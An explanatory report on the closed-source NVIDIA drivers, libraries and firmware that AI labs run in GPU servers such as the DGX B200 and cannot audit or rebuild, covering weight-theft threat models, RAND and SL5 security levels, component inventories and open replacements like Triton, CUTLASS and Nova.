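# Closed-source drivers, libraries and firmware that AI labs cannot rebuild or audit

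## Why AI labs run vendor code they cannot rebuild or audit

AI labs train and run their models on servers they buy or rent from other companies. Much of the code in those servers comes only as vendor binaries, which are compiled software supplied without the source code needed to read or rebuild it. Some of this code runs in the operating system, and the rest runs on small processors inside the graphics chips, network cards and server board.

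A security team that distrusts a program can ordinarily audit its source code and then compile that source itself, so that the code it runs is the code it read. It can do neither with most of the vendor binaries in a GPU server. This matters because the same servers hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND (2024), the American policy research institute, focused its study of AI security on the weights because anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, for little more than the price of the computing.

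### One server

For example, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, describes experiments on a machine with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. A frontier model may need several such machines, since its weights can take up terabytes. Encryption can protect the weights on disk and on their way to the GPU. But the weights must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory when it computes with them, and code that controls the GPU at that moment may be able to access them.

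A researcher's program almost always multiplies matrices by calling a math library, a collection of routines that the vendor has tuned for its chips. NVIDIA ships such libraries with CUDA, its toolkit for programming GPUs. The work then passes to the GPU through the driver, the software an operating system uses to control a device. The GPU also runs firmware, which is code that runs on a device's own processors, outside the server's operating system. On an H100, an important part of the firmware runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the chip and manages its resources.

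Two more devices in the same server run their own firmware. The network interface card (NIC) moves data between the server and the network, including the weights whenever someone loads them from another machine. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that lets administrators power, configure and reflash the server remotely. Gu and colleagues list the BMC as one route an attacker could use to interfere with a GPU's configuration.

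NVIDIA has published the source of the driver modules that run in the operating system's kernel, but the rest of the driver, the CUDA runtime and the GPU firmware are still available only as binaries. These closed parts limited what Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, could learn about how the H100's security features work. They added logging to the open driver to see what it sent to the chip, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed parts from outside, and compared their guesses with NVIDIA's patents. They still could not establish which of two processors inside the GPU switches on its protected mode. They think the answer makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

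Poor visibility into AI supply chains is common well beyond the frontier labs. In Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of participants said their organisation had a limited or partial view of its own. The survey had only 18 respondents, so this is weak evidence.

### Three obstacles

A lab cannot run its own build of GPU firmware because it lacks the source code, the licence may forbid reverse-engineering the binary, and the hardware rejects firmware the vendor has not signed.

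Without source code, engineers have only machine instructions, which lack most of the names, comments and structure that made the program understandable to its developers. They can still reverse engineer the program by working backwards from the instructions, but this is slow.

Reverse engineering vendor code may be a breach of contract. NVIDIA (2024) forbids customers to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble its server GPU firmware, or to "attempt in any other manner to obtain source code". NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA and the driver, has a similar ban and also forbids bypassing any security or authentication mechanism. A set of general NVIDIA licence terms (2024) makes an exception where the law specifically requires that customers be free to reverse engineer, so what a lab may do depends on which contract covers the component and which country's law applies. These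 are standard terms, and a lab that buys tens of thousands of GPUs may have privately negotiated better ones.

The hardware uses hashes and digital signatures to refuse firmware that the vendor has not signed. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a value that the vendor computes from the file's hash with a secret number called the signing key. The device carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but not make one. When the H100 starts, the driver sends it the GSP firmware, and a security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature before it lets the GSP run anything.

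If NVIDIA published the complete source of the GSP firmware and dropped every licence restriction, a lab could audit the code, which would be very valuable, and compile it. But the lab could not sign its own build, so the GPU would not load it. The lab would have to keep running NVIDIA's binary, and would need further proof that this binary came from the published source.

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA cards, written outside the company. With the RTX 40 generation of consumer GPUs, it has to load NVIDIA's binary GSP firmware, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. That firmware does much of the driver's job, so nobody outside NVIDIA can read or rebuild that part, even though the driver itself is open.

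Math libraries are easier to replace. They are closed and the licence restricts them, but no chip checks for a vendor's signature before a program calls a matrix routine, so a lab with enough skill and patience can write its own routines.

### The vendors' case for closure

NVIDIA does not give reasons for the restrictions in its licences, so some of them have to be inferred from the terms. The obvious reason is to protect trade secrets. The general terms forbid customers to derive the software's "underlying ideas, algorithm or structure", which a competitor would want. One clause in the CUDA licence bars customers from reverse engineering CUDA's output to run it on other companies' chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, that clause appears to target projects such as ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers, but this is the outlet's interpretation,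 and NVIDIA had not yet answered its request for comment. Another reason is that the CUDA software may include code that belongs to NVIDIA's own licensors, which NVIDIA may have no right to publish.

Vendors can also make two security arguments, and the much stronger one is that chips should run only firmware the vendor has signed. Firmware implements the GPU's other protections, so an attacker who can replace it can switch off memory isolation and encryption. If the chip accepted a lab's own builds, it would also accept the builds of anyone who broke into the lab's build system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written by advocates for the customers, likewise requires that AI chips near the most sensitive weights accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

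The weaker half of the argument is that secrecy itself hinders attackers, because flaws are harder to find in code they cannot read. This is partly right, and the American government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce recommends obfuscation to make reverse engineering more expensive. But a well-funded attacker can pay for that work or steal the source, while customers who respect their contracts are reliably kept out. RAND's examples of breached companies include Microsoft, which confirmed in 2022 that the Lapsus$ hacking group had taken source code from it.

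Customers can therefore accept that vendors sign the code and still object to keeping the source secret. A vendor can show a customer its source without handing over the signing key, and can protect trade secrets with a confidentiality agreement. Customers also object to bearing the losses that flaws cause. NVIDIA supplies CUDA "as is", with all faults, and caps its total liability at ten US dollars. If a lab loses its weights through a flaw in CUDA, it bears practically the whole loss, even though it was not permitted to look for the flaw.

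### Six ways a vendor binary can fail the lab

"We cannot trust the firmware" can refer to any of six different failures, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another.

1. **Tampering between vendor and lab.** The vendor produces a sound binary and someone alters or replaces it on the way, perhaps on a download server or at a reseller. In December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package named "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public index of Python software. It mimicked a component of the machine-learning framework PyTorch and stole data from the machines that installed it. PyTorch is open source, which did not help the people who had downloaded a finished package.

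2. **A stolen signing key.** An attacker who has the vendor's key can sign any firmware at all, and devices will accept it as genuine. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, intruders used a cryptographic key to forge login tokens and read the accounts of dozens of organisations. That key vouched for logins and not for code, but RAND also reports hundreds of malicious programs that relied on code-signing keys stolen from Microsoft.

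3. **A compromised vendor build system or employee.** Here the attacker gets in before the vendor signs, and the vendor puts its genuine signature on altered code. SolarWinds, whose software many governments and corporations use, is the standard case. In 2020, as Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recount, hackers broke into its systems, inserted malicious code into an update and gained access to thousands of networks. Microsoft, Intel and Cisco were among the companies affected, and all three are suppliers to AI labs.

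4. **A vendor compelled by a state.** A government orders the vendor to ship a weakened or malicious version, or reaches a secret agreement with it. The best-documented relative of this is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence covertly bought. They read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. Strictly that was ownership and not compulsion, but the customer's position is the same, because the vendor is working against it.

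5. **An honest flaw.** Nobody means any harm and the code has a hole in it. A breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte brought to light firmware vulnerabilities that put millions of data-centre servers at risk. It is an awkward example for anyone who thinks closed firmware is safer, given how the flaws came out.

6. **A vendor that ends support.** Old flaws stay open because no more patches arrive. The SamSam ransomware earned its makers a reported $5.9 million by 2018 using vulnerabilities that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. Its victims ran systems that nobody had updated. With a closed component, the customer may have no update to install and no means of making one. NVIDIA issues CUDA patches "at its option", and may end the licence if it decides that continued use is no longer commercially viable, at which point the customer must destroy its copies.

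A valid signature shows that nobody altered the code between the vendor and the lab, provided the signing key is still secret. It doesn't protect the lab when the vendor signs bad code, knowingly or not, or when no new code arrives.

### Which attacker, and what RAND asks of suppliers

How much of this a lab should worry about depends on who wants to steal its weights. RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each, based on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The requirements concerning suppliers get much stricter at higher levels.

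| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND asks concerning suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and "spray and pray" attacks | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Have the security team review every new vendor |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Hold any supplier that could reach sensitive material to the lab's own standard of security |
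| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Audit the source code of all hardware; use only software that meets SLSA Level 3 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Take software and hardware only from in-house teams or extremely reliable sources |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for documenting how a supplier built a piece of software. RAND notes that it covers only the build process and does not rule out tampering with the source or malice by the supplier. RAND also names network cards and GPUs as "a particularly large gap" in source auditing.

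The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with engineers from the frontier labs, published a first draft of its standard for SL5, the top security level, in March 2026. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) is written as a supplement to the US government's main catalogue of security controls. It assumes attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the job with a budget of up to $1 billion and can draw on state infrastructure and on access built up over decades. RAND considered only the theft of weights, but the SL5 draft also covers sabotage and loss of availability, so a vendor's withdrawal of support falls within its scope.

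An attacker on that scale has the resources to target suppliers first. RAND cites press reports that the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme first attacked five vendors, and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously slow the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The task force hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

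To carry out the source audit at SL4, a lab that buys its GPUs from NVIDIA needs code that NVIDIA does not release. At SL5, the lab must decide whether NVIDIA is an extremely reliable source, though RAND would prefer the national security community to make that judgement.

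## Listing the closed components of a GPU server

A lab has to know which vendor binaries it runs before it can replace, check or confine any of them. It usually has to list them itself, using the server maker's firmware releases, the software on the disk and information read from a running machine.

NVIDIA's DGX B200, for example, has eight Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. Its motherboard tray holds the CPUs and the BMC, and its GPU tray holds the GPUs and the NVSwitches, which connect the GPUs to each other. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists the firmware for both trays as of July 2026. The list has 25 entries and names eight companies besides NVIDIA, including Broadcom, Intel, Samsung and the power-supply maker Delta. Some entries are alternatives, because one machine may have Samsung drives and another may have Micron drives.

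Those 25 entries don't include the GSP firmware, which is among the most important closed code in the server. NVIDIA ships it with the driver, so an engineer who copied only the server's firmware list would miss it. The files are in the operating system's ordinary firmware folder, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*.

A lab can also identify closed components from the software on the server's disk. The command `nvidia-smi -q` prints the version of the GSP firmware, and `modinfo nvidia` shows whether the kernel modules are open or proprietary. The package manager lists most of the libraries. For the rest of the hardware, the lab can query the BMC through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers over a network.

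A third source, useful as a cross-check, is a public NVIDIA service that provides reference values, the hashes that a device's firmware should match. Anyone can download the service's index, which has identifiers for GPU drivers, video BIOS releases, ConnectX-7 network firmware and NVSwitch firmware, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body. If a machine reports a version that isn't in the index, someone should find out why.

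### The processors inside the GPU

A Blackwell GPU contains several small processors that run NVIDIA's firmware, and three of them matter most for security.

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts as soon as the GPU has power, before the server's driver loads. Its first instructions are in read-only memory inside the chip, so neither NVIDIA nor an attacker can change them after manufacture. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP must approve other firmware before it can run. The FSP also controls persistent settings, including whether the GPU starts in confidential computing mode, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU keeps these settings in its own storage, so reinstalling the operating system does not reset them.

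The GSP carries out requests from the kernel driver, the only software it communicates with. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP.

SEC2, the Secure Processor, handles much of confidential computing. NVIDIA's patents describe it isolating protected GPU memory, decrypting incoming data and wiping memory after use. It also signs the GPU's hardware attestation, a report of what firmware the device started with. Programs can reach SEC2 through the CUDA user-mode driver as well as through the kernel, so more attackers might be able to exploit a flaw in it than a flaw in the GSP.

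The Linux kernel documentation describes no role for SEC2 in starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but Gu and colleagues read the open driver as allowing SEC2 to start the GSP on Blackwell. Both could be right if NVIDIA supports two startup methods. An inventory only needs to record that SEC2 runs closed code and holds keys.

The video BIOS (VBIOS) is firmware in a memory chip attached to the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes it as a container that holds code for several internal processors, so one inventory entry for the VBIOS can cover several programs. On the older Ampere generation, one of those programs runs on the GSP before the driver loads.

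### What "open driver" leaves closed

NVIDIA licenses its five open kernel modules under the MIT licence and the GPLv2. Blackwell GPUs require these modules, as does confidential computing on any GPU generation. A lab with a DGX B200 can therefore truthfully say that it runs an open-source driver that it compiled itself.

That statement covers only the kernel modules. Programs that use the GPU also load a user-mode driver, which is the same closed binary whichever kernel modules the lab chooses. The open modules cannot run the GPU without the GSP firmware.

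In 2022, when NVIDIA first released the open modules, the blog threedots.ovh compared the file sizes. The main part of the proprietary kernel driver was 44 megabytes, the open equivalent was 6.3, and the GSP firmware was 39. The 38-megabyte difference between the drivers is a poor measure of how much code NVIDIA moved into the GPU, because the proprietary driver also contained other GPU firmware. The blog found about 10 megabytes of code in the GSP firmware's main program, and most of the rest was data. Still, NVIDIA could open the kernel modules without publishing the code that it had moved to the GSP.

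On older GPUs, a customer could switch off the GSP firmware and use the proprietary modules, which did the same work in closed code on the CPU. The open modules require the GSP firmware, so a B200 owner cannot avoid it.

The open driver is still an improvement, because closed code in the kernel can read all of the server's memory and use its network connections. Closed code on the GSP has to go through the open driver or access the server's memory from outside, and the lab can restrict both. The lab can also see every request the driver sends to the GSP, but not how the GSP carries it out.

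A lab that builds the modules itself still cannot update them separately, because NVIDIA requires every part of the driver to come from the same release. To get a security fix in the open code, the lab must also take the new GSP firmware and user-mode binaries, even if it has tested the old ones for months.

Open kernel drivers still depend on NVIDIA's closed components. In late November 2026, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported that the GSP on a Titan RTX had stopped responding to the open 615 driver and that only a reboot restored the card. Outside developers have now written another open kernel driver, Nvdriver, with help from Anthropic's Claude. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) notes that this driver also needs NVIDIA's user-mode libraries.

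### Libraries with mixed licences

Some of the libraries above the driver are open source and others are closed. cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, is closed. The January 2025 version of NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* lets developers distribute cuBLAS and the CUDA runtime with their own programs, but only as unmodified object code.

cuDNN supplies routines for neural networks and is partly open. NVIDIA's *cuDNN Frontend (FE)* offers an MIT-licensed interface and a growing set of open kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU, including some for attention. The library behind the interface had a proprietary licence when NVIDIA released version 8.6, and NVIDIA still applies the word "open-source" only to the frontend and those kernels. An inventory should therefore have two entries for cuDNN.

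NCCL moves data between GPUs, in one server or across many. Its source is public, and NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.29.7* changed the licence to Apache 2.0. But the NCCL package that NVIDIA puts on PyPI has no source files, so a lab that installs it runs a vendor binary, though it could have built NCCL itself. Even the lab's own build would need closed software. Debian, the Linux distribution, keeps NCCL outside its main archive because NCCL is useful only with the proprietary CUDA toolkit.

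### The component table

The table covers the DGX B200 and the NVIDIA software that a lab would normally run on it.

| Component | Supplier | Delivered as | How the lab updates it | What it can read or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver modules | NVIDIA | Source, or ready-made binary | Driver release, or own build | All server memory and every request to the GPU |
| User-mode driver, CUDA runtime | NVIDIA | Binary | Driver and CUDA releases | All data in any program that uses the GPU |
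| cuBLAS | NVIDIA | Binary | CUDA release or Python package | The matrices it multiplies, and the rest of the program's data |
| cuDNN | NVIDIA | Binary, with an open frontend and some open kernels | Separate package | Same as cuBLAS |
| NCCL | NVIDIA | Source, or ready-made binary | Package, or own build | Data that GPUs exchange |
| GSP firmware | NVIDIA | Signed binary | With the driver | GPU memory and settings |
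| FSP | NVIDIA | Code fixed in silicon, plus signed binary | Fixed code never; the rest probably with the GPU tray | Which firmware the GPU accepts, and its saved settings |
| SEC2 | NVIDIA | Signed binary | Not clearly documented for Blackwell | Encryption keys, protected GPU memory, the hardware attestation |
| VBIOS | NVIDIA | Signed binary | GPU tray package | How the GPU starts |
| NVSwitch firmware | NVIDIA | Signed binary | GPU tray package | Traffic between the eight GPUs |
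| HMC, the GPU tray's management controller | NVIDIA | Signed binary | GPU tray package | GPU tray settings and firmware updates |
| Server boot firmware (SBIOS) | NVIDIA, original author not named | Signed binary | Through the BMC or the operating system | All server memory, before the operating system starts |
| BMC | NVIDIA, original author not named | Signed binary | Through its own network interface or the operating system | Power, boot device, other firmware |
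| NICs and data processing units (DPUs) | NVIDIA, Intel | Binary, signed on recent NVIDIA cards | Separate packages for some cards | Network traffic, and any memory the server lets them reach |
| External root-of-trust chips | Microchip, with NVIDIA packages | Code fixed in silicon, plus signed binary | Motherboard and GPU tray packages | Which BMC, boot and GPU tray firmware may run |
| PCIe switches and retimers | Broadcom, Astera Labs | Binary | Component and GPU tray packages | Data moving between CPUs, GPUs and NICs |
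| Drives | Samsung, Micron, Kioxia | Binary | Component package | Stored data |

A DPU is a network card with a general-purpose computer on it, which can run its own operating system. An external root-of-trust chip sits beside another component and checks its firmware before letting it start. Gu and colleagues identify the GPU's chip as Microchip's CEC1736, based on a post by an NVIDIA engineer. A retimer cleans up fast electrical signals on long connections. It also runs software, though most people would not expect it to.

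The update column also shows who can change a component. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, an administrator can install firmware from the server's operating system or over the network through the BMC. Anyone who controls the operating system or the BMC can therefore send new firmware to most of the machine, and only the signature check can block it. The guide's sample commands use "admin" as both the BMC's user name and its password, which would be unsafe on a real server.

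Installed firmware updates take effect only after a reset or power cycle. A new BMC image needs a BMC reset, and the GPU tray needs the server to power off and on. New root-of-trust firmware takes effect only after someone cuts the mains power to the machine. An inventory should therefore record both the running version and the version the lab last installed.

### Ranking the components

A lab cannot give all 17 rows equal attention, but it can roughly rank them by whether each component can read the unencrypted weights, whether it can send data out of the server, and whether it survives a reinstall of the operating system. An attacker who wants to copy the weights needs the first two. The third determines whether the lab can remove the attacker by wiping the disk.

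| Component | Sees unencrypted weights | Can send data out | Survives a reinstall |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | Yes | Yes, if the program has network access | No |
| GSP firmware | Yes | Only with help from the host or another device | No |
| BMC | Not directly, but it can take over the host | Yes | Yes |
| NIC | Often | Yes | Yes |

**cuBLAS** receives the weights as ordinary numbers because it has to multiply them. Part of the library runs on the CPU inside the lab's own program, with that program's permissions, so it can connect to the internet if the program can. The library is a file on disk, so a reinstall removes a bad copy unless the lab reinstalls the same bad release.

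**GSP firmware.** The GSP can read GPU memory even in confidential computing mode. When the driver requests data from the protected region, the GSP fetches the data and encrypts it before sending it, so it must have had access to the unencrypted data. Because the GSP has no network port, to get the weights out it would have to pass them to a NIC or place them in server memory for other software to send. The driver loads this firmware from disk each time the GPU starts, so a reinstall replaces it but leaves the VBIOS in place.

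**Baseboard management controller (BMC).** In normal use the BMC does not need to access the weights, but it can restart the server from a disk image that an administrator supplies over the network, and software on that image can read any unencrypted drive. It can also try to install different boot firmware, which would run beneath the operating system the next time someone loads the weights. The BMC usually has its own network port and keeps running when the server is off. Its firmware is on its own chip, so reinstalling the operating system does not change it.

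**NIC.** Whether the network card can read the weights depends on the lab. If software encrypts them before they reach the card, the card handles only ciphertext. In training clusters, though, NICs often copy data directly into and out of GPU memory to save time, and then the card can read whatever the GPUs send. The card is built to send data out, and its firmware is stored in its own memory.

This puts the NIC first in an ordinary cluster and the BMC a close second, since the BMC needs one more step to reach the weights. cuBLAS comes third. The GSP firmware comes fourth because it depends on other components to get data out, and a lab can watch or block those. If the lab encrypts all traffic between servers and stops the NIC from reading other memory, the NIC drops below the BMC.

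The method has two weaknesses. It scores components one at a time, while a capable attacker would combine them, for instance by using GPU firmware to read the weights and a NIC to send them. It also covers only theft. A lab that follows the SL5 draft has to consider sabotage too, and should add a fourth question about whether the component can corrupt results or stop the machine. A power supply would then rank much higher, because it can stop the machine even though it handles no data.

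### Where inventories fail

The vendor's list can lose entries between releases. NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.6*, an early firmware list for the same DGX B200, had separate lines for the ConnectX-7 cluster card, the ConnectX-7 storage card and the BlueField-3 DPU, but the July 2026 list has none of them. Most likely, NVIDIA now distributes their firmware elsewhere. A lab that worked only from the latest list would miss the components that came first in the ranking.

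One entry can also cover several programs. In its bill of materials for the DGX GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system, NVIDIA gives an exact version for each monitoring tool but only one number for a bundle of BMC, FPGA and root-of-trust firmware. (An FPGA is a chip whose circuits are set by a file.) In NVIDIA's manual for its NVLink switches, the BMC image alone is about 65 megabytes, large enough to hold an operating system and many libraries. If someone finds a flaw in one of those libraries, the lab cannot tell from the bundle's version number whether it is affected. A lab can ask for a more detailed breakdown when it negotiates the purchase.

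A single component can contain several pieces of firmware. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on upgrading the BlueField-2 shows that the DPU has its own BMC and root-of-trust chip, each with separate firmware. The server therefore has a second management controller on what looks like a network card. The Delta power supplies in the DGX B200 have three firmware images each.

Many labs buy NVIDIA's GPU tray inside a server from Dell, Cisco or another company. These companies release their own firmware versions, and NVIDIA's DGX list does not describe their machines. For example, Cisco's guide to its C880A M8 server gives version 40.47.2526 for the ConnectX-8 network card, while NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* gives 40.48.1132. Both versions may be sound, but the lab needs to know which one it has and who tested it. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) warn that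 the general release is not for "GB/B customers", apparently buyers of its Blackwell systems, who should use a separate package, so two cards of the same model can have different correct versions.

Different server models can also share firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists the same BMC and boot firmware versions as the list for the B200. A flaw in either would affect both generations, so the lab should be able to search its inventory by component as well as by server model.

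A search of the disk can miss libraries. NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS and the CUDA runtime in a form that developers can build into another program, leaving no separate library file for a scanner to find. Python packages may also include their own copies, so one server can hold several versions of the same library.

Finally, the tools list only the components they can reach when they run. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article explains that the BMC's inventory screen by design omits the GPU tray's firmware whenever the server is off. A scan of a data centre with some servers off would therefore miss some of the lab's closed components. Because the BMC's own firmware compiles the inventory, a compromised BMC could also falsely report the expected version of its own firmware.

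## Replacing closed components with open or in-house ones

A lab that cannot audit a vendor binary may be able to replace it. Control SA-20 in the SL5 draft requires an organisation to "reimplement or custom develop" critical components. It is meant for components that probably cannot be trusted and whose risks no other control reduces enough. Thiergart and colleagues apply it wherever supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and want the lab to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain what it builds. The draft leaves the list of components blank, so each lab has to decide which ones qualify.

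The components that are easiest to replace are not the ones ranked most dangerous. A lab can rewrite a math library, but no open firmware is in wide use for the network cards at the top of the ranking.

### Math libraries

Most replacements for cuBLAS and cuDNN start from Triton or CUTLASS. Triton is an open-source language and compiler that OpenAI developed from research at Harvard. An engineer describes an operation on blocks of numbers, and the compiler divides the work among the GPU's threads. CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library of C++ templates for matrix routines, is harder to use but gives more control over the hardware.

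The main drawback is lost speed, which several 2026 papers measured. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) timed a 53-line Triton program on large square matrices. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used matrix sizes from 16 open-weight models and presented Triton code that reproduces cuBLAS's output bit for bit. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) compared CUTLASS with cuBLAS in a physics simulation. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covered attention, the step in which a language model relates each part of its input to the others. A coding agent wrote the attention routines in plain CUDA, without CUTLASS, cuBLAS or cuDNN.

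| Open substitute | Compared with | GPU | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, square matrices (Yadav and colleagues) | cuBLAS | H100 | 76–98% |
| Triton, square matrices (Yadav and colleagues) | cuBLAS | B200 | 62–70% |
| Tuned Triton, large model layers (Yang and colleagues) | cuBLAS | GB300 | 69–91% |
| CUTLASS, larger problems (*Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers*) | cuBLAS | GB200 | Within 2% |
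| Plain CUDA attention (Oliaro and colleagues) | Fastest alternative, including cuDNN | H200 | 110% on average |
| Plain CUDA attention (Oliaro and colleagues) | Fastest alternative, including cuDNN | B200 | 107% on average |

At the B200 speeds that Yadav and colleagues measured, a lab would need 1.4 to 1.6 times as many GPUs for its matrix multiplication. This would be very expensive for a frontier lab, though a more carefully tuned program would narrow the gap. A lab can also recover time by merging a multiplication with the operation that follows it. Yang and colleagues' merged routines ran at 95–168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate step. The gains came mostly from launching one GPU program instead of two.

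CUTLASS and cuBLAS nearly tied because cuBLAS was itself running CUTLASS-generated code. That result may not carry over to AI work, because the simulation used double-precision numbers, which AI models rarely need. For the 16-bit formats they do use, cuBLAS also has a separate family of routines called nvjet. Yang and colleagues found a bug in nvjet that drops the last few terms of some sums.

The averages for attention also slightly overstate the new code's performance. cuDNN was the fastest existing option in 92 of the 124 B200 cases, and the new code matched or beat the best alternative in only 63. (Yadav and colleagues found cuDNN's attention slower than the older open FlashAttention-2 on every GPU, but they called it through PyTorch, which may not have chosen cuDNN's fastest version.) The new routines also cover only the forward pass, so a lab could use them to run a model but not to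 train one. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) covers both the forward and backward passes. On a B200, its routine was 11.7% faster overall than FlashAttention-4, the leading open version, for ordinary attention, and 3.1% faster for the causal kind that language models use.

Writing such code used to take expert teams months for each GPU generation. Oliaro and colleagues' agent produced its 13,800 lines between June and August 2026, guided by 162 messages from a person who wrote none of the code. This makes replacement much less work, but somebody still has to audit the new code, or the lab will still be running a program that nobody there has read.

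At least one frontier lab, China's DeepSeek, has already dropped cuBLAS. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing it "end-to-end" with DeepGEMM, the lab's own open-source library. DeepSeek wanted reproducible results, and cuBLAS changes its method with batch size, so a request could get slightly different numbers depending on what else the GPU was processing. After further tuning, DeepSeek's version matched or beat the usual method in most major cases.

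Replacing cuBLAS removes a lot of closed code from a program, but the security gain is limited because the program still loads NVIDIA's user-mode driver and usually its CUDA runtime. These have the same access to the program's data and network connections that cuBLAS had, so the lab still has to trust NVIDIA.

Owning the routines can also help a lab protect its weights. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an attacker could send weights out by chaining together operations that the lab has approved individually, which current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent. They suggest, among other things, running only merged routines that someone has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. That verification would be very difficult for a library whose code the lab can't read.

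### The compiler underneath

Triton and CUTLASS both depend on a closed NVIDIA program called ptxas. A compiler first turns the source into PTX, a documented, readable language for an idealised GPU. ptxas then turns PTX into SASS, the instructions the chip executes, and chooses the registers and the order of instructions. A malicious ptxas could insert harmful code into a routine even if the source contains none.

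If a program arrives as PTX without machine code, the driver translates the PTX when it loads the program. Yang and colleagues point out that a driver update can then change a program's numerical results even if the program itself hasn't changed. A lab can avoid this by running ptxas on an isolated build machine and sending only machine code to the cluster. The compiler then never runs on a server that holds weights, though the lab still has to trust its output.

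Newer tools add more closed steps. CuTile, NVIDIA's rival to Triton, needs NVIDIA's tileiras compiler and reached only 52–79% of cuBLAS's speed in Yadav and colleagues' tests. FlashAttention-4 is written in CuTe-DSL, a Python language within CUTLASS, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). NVIDIA shipped CuTe-DSL's compiler as a binary package when it released the language in 2025.

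NVIDIA offers no public assembler for SASS on recent data-centre GPUs, so outsiders have built their own. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) describes extending the open assembler cuAssembler to Hopper, the H100's generation. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, worked out the encoding by comparing machine code with its disassembled text in 3,225 compiled files. The resulting assembler, F2Asm, reproduced all 3.4 billion bytes of code in those files exactly, and it rejects any instruction whose encoding its training data doesn't determine.

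F2Asm is an assembler, so it only encodes instructions that something else has chosen and does not replace ptxas. It would let a lab correct machine code by hand after reviewing it. It depends on NVIDIA's closed disassembler, which Gai found sometimes prints identical text for different instructions. A reviewer who reads only that text can therefore miss a difference. The method involves disassembling NVIDIA's libraries, so a lab should check its licence before copying the method.

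### Drivers

Blackwell clusters require NVIDIA's open kernel modules. Nova is a second open driver, written in Rust as part of Linux and intended to succeed Nouveau. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* explains that Nova's lower half, Nova-Core, starts the GSP and exchanges commands with it through a queue. Other drivers can be built on top of Nova-Core.

Nova is still unfinished. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* reports improvements to GSP startup and to Hopper and Blackwell support. *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that part of the code for sharing a GPU between virtual machines is going into Linux 7.5, and the rest will not arrive before 7.6. NVIDIA builds its CUDA user-mode driver for its own kernel modules, so an AI lab cannot simply switch to Nova.

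Even a finished Nova would leave the firmware closed. The Linux kernel documentation describes how it starts a Hopper or Blackwell GPU:

1. Nova waits for the FSP, the GPU's security processor, to finish its own startup.
2. It sends the FSP the memory address of a first piece of firmware, called the FMC, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC.
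4. The FMC checks the GSP firmware and starts it.

Like Nouveau, Nova still has to load NVIDIA's binaries. The message in step 2 carries one signature and one key, and it has no field for a second signature from the GPU's owner.

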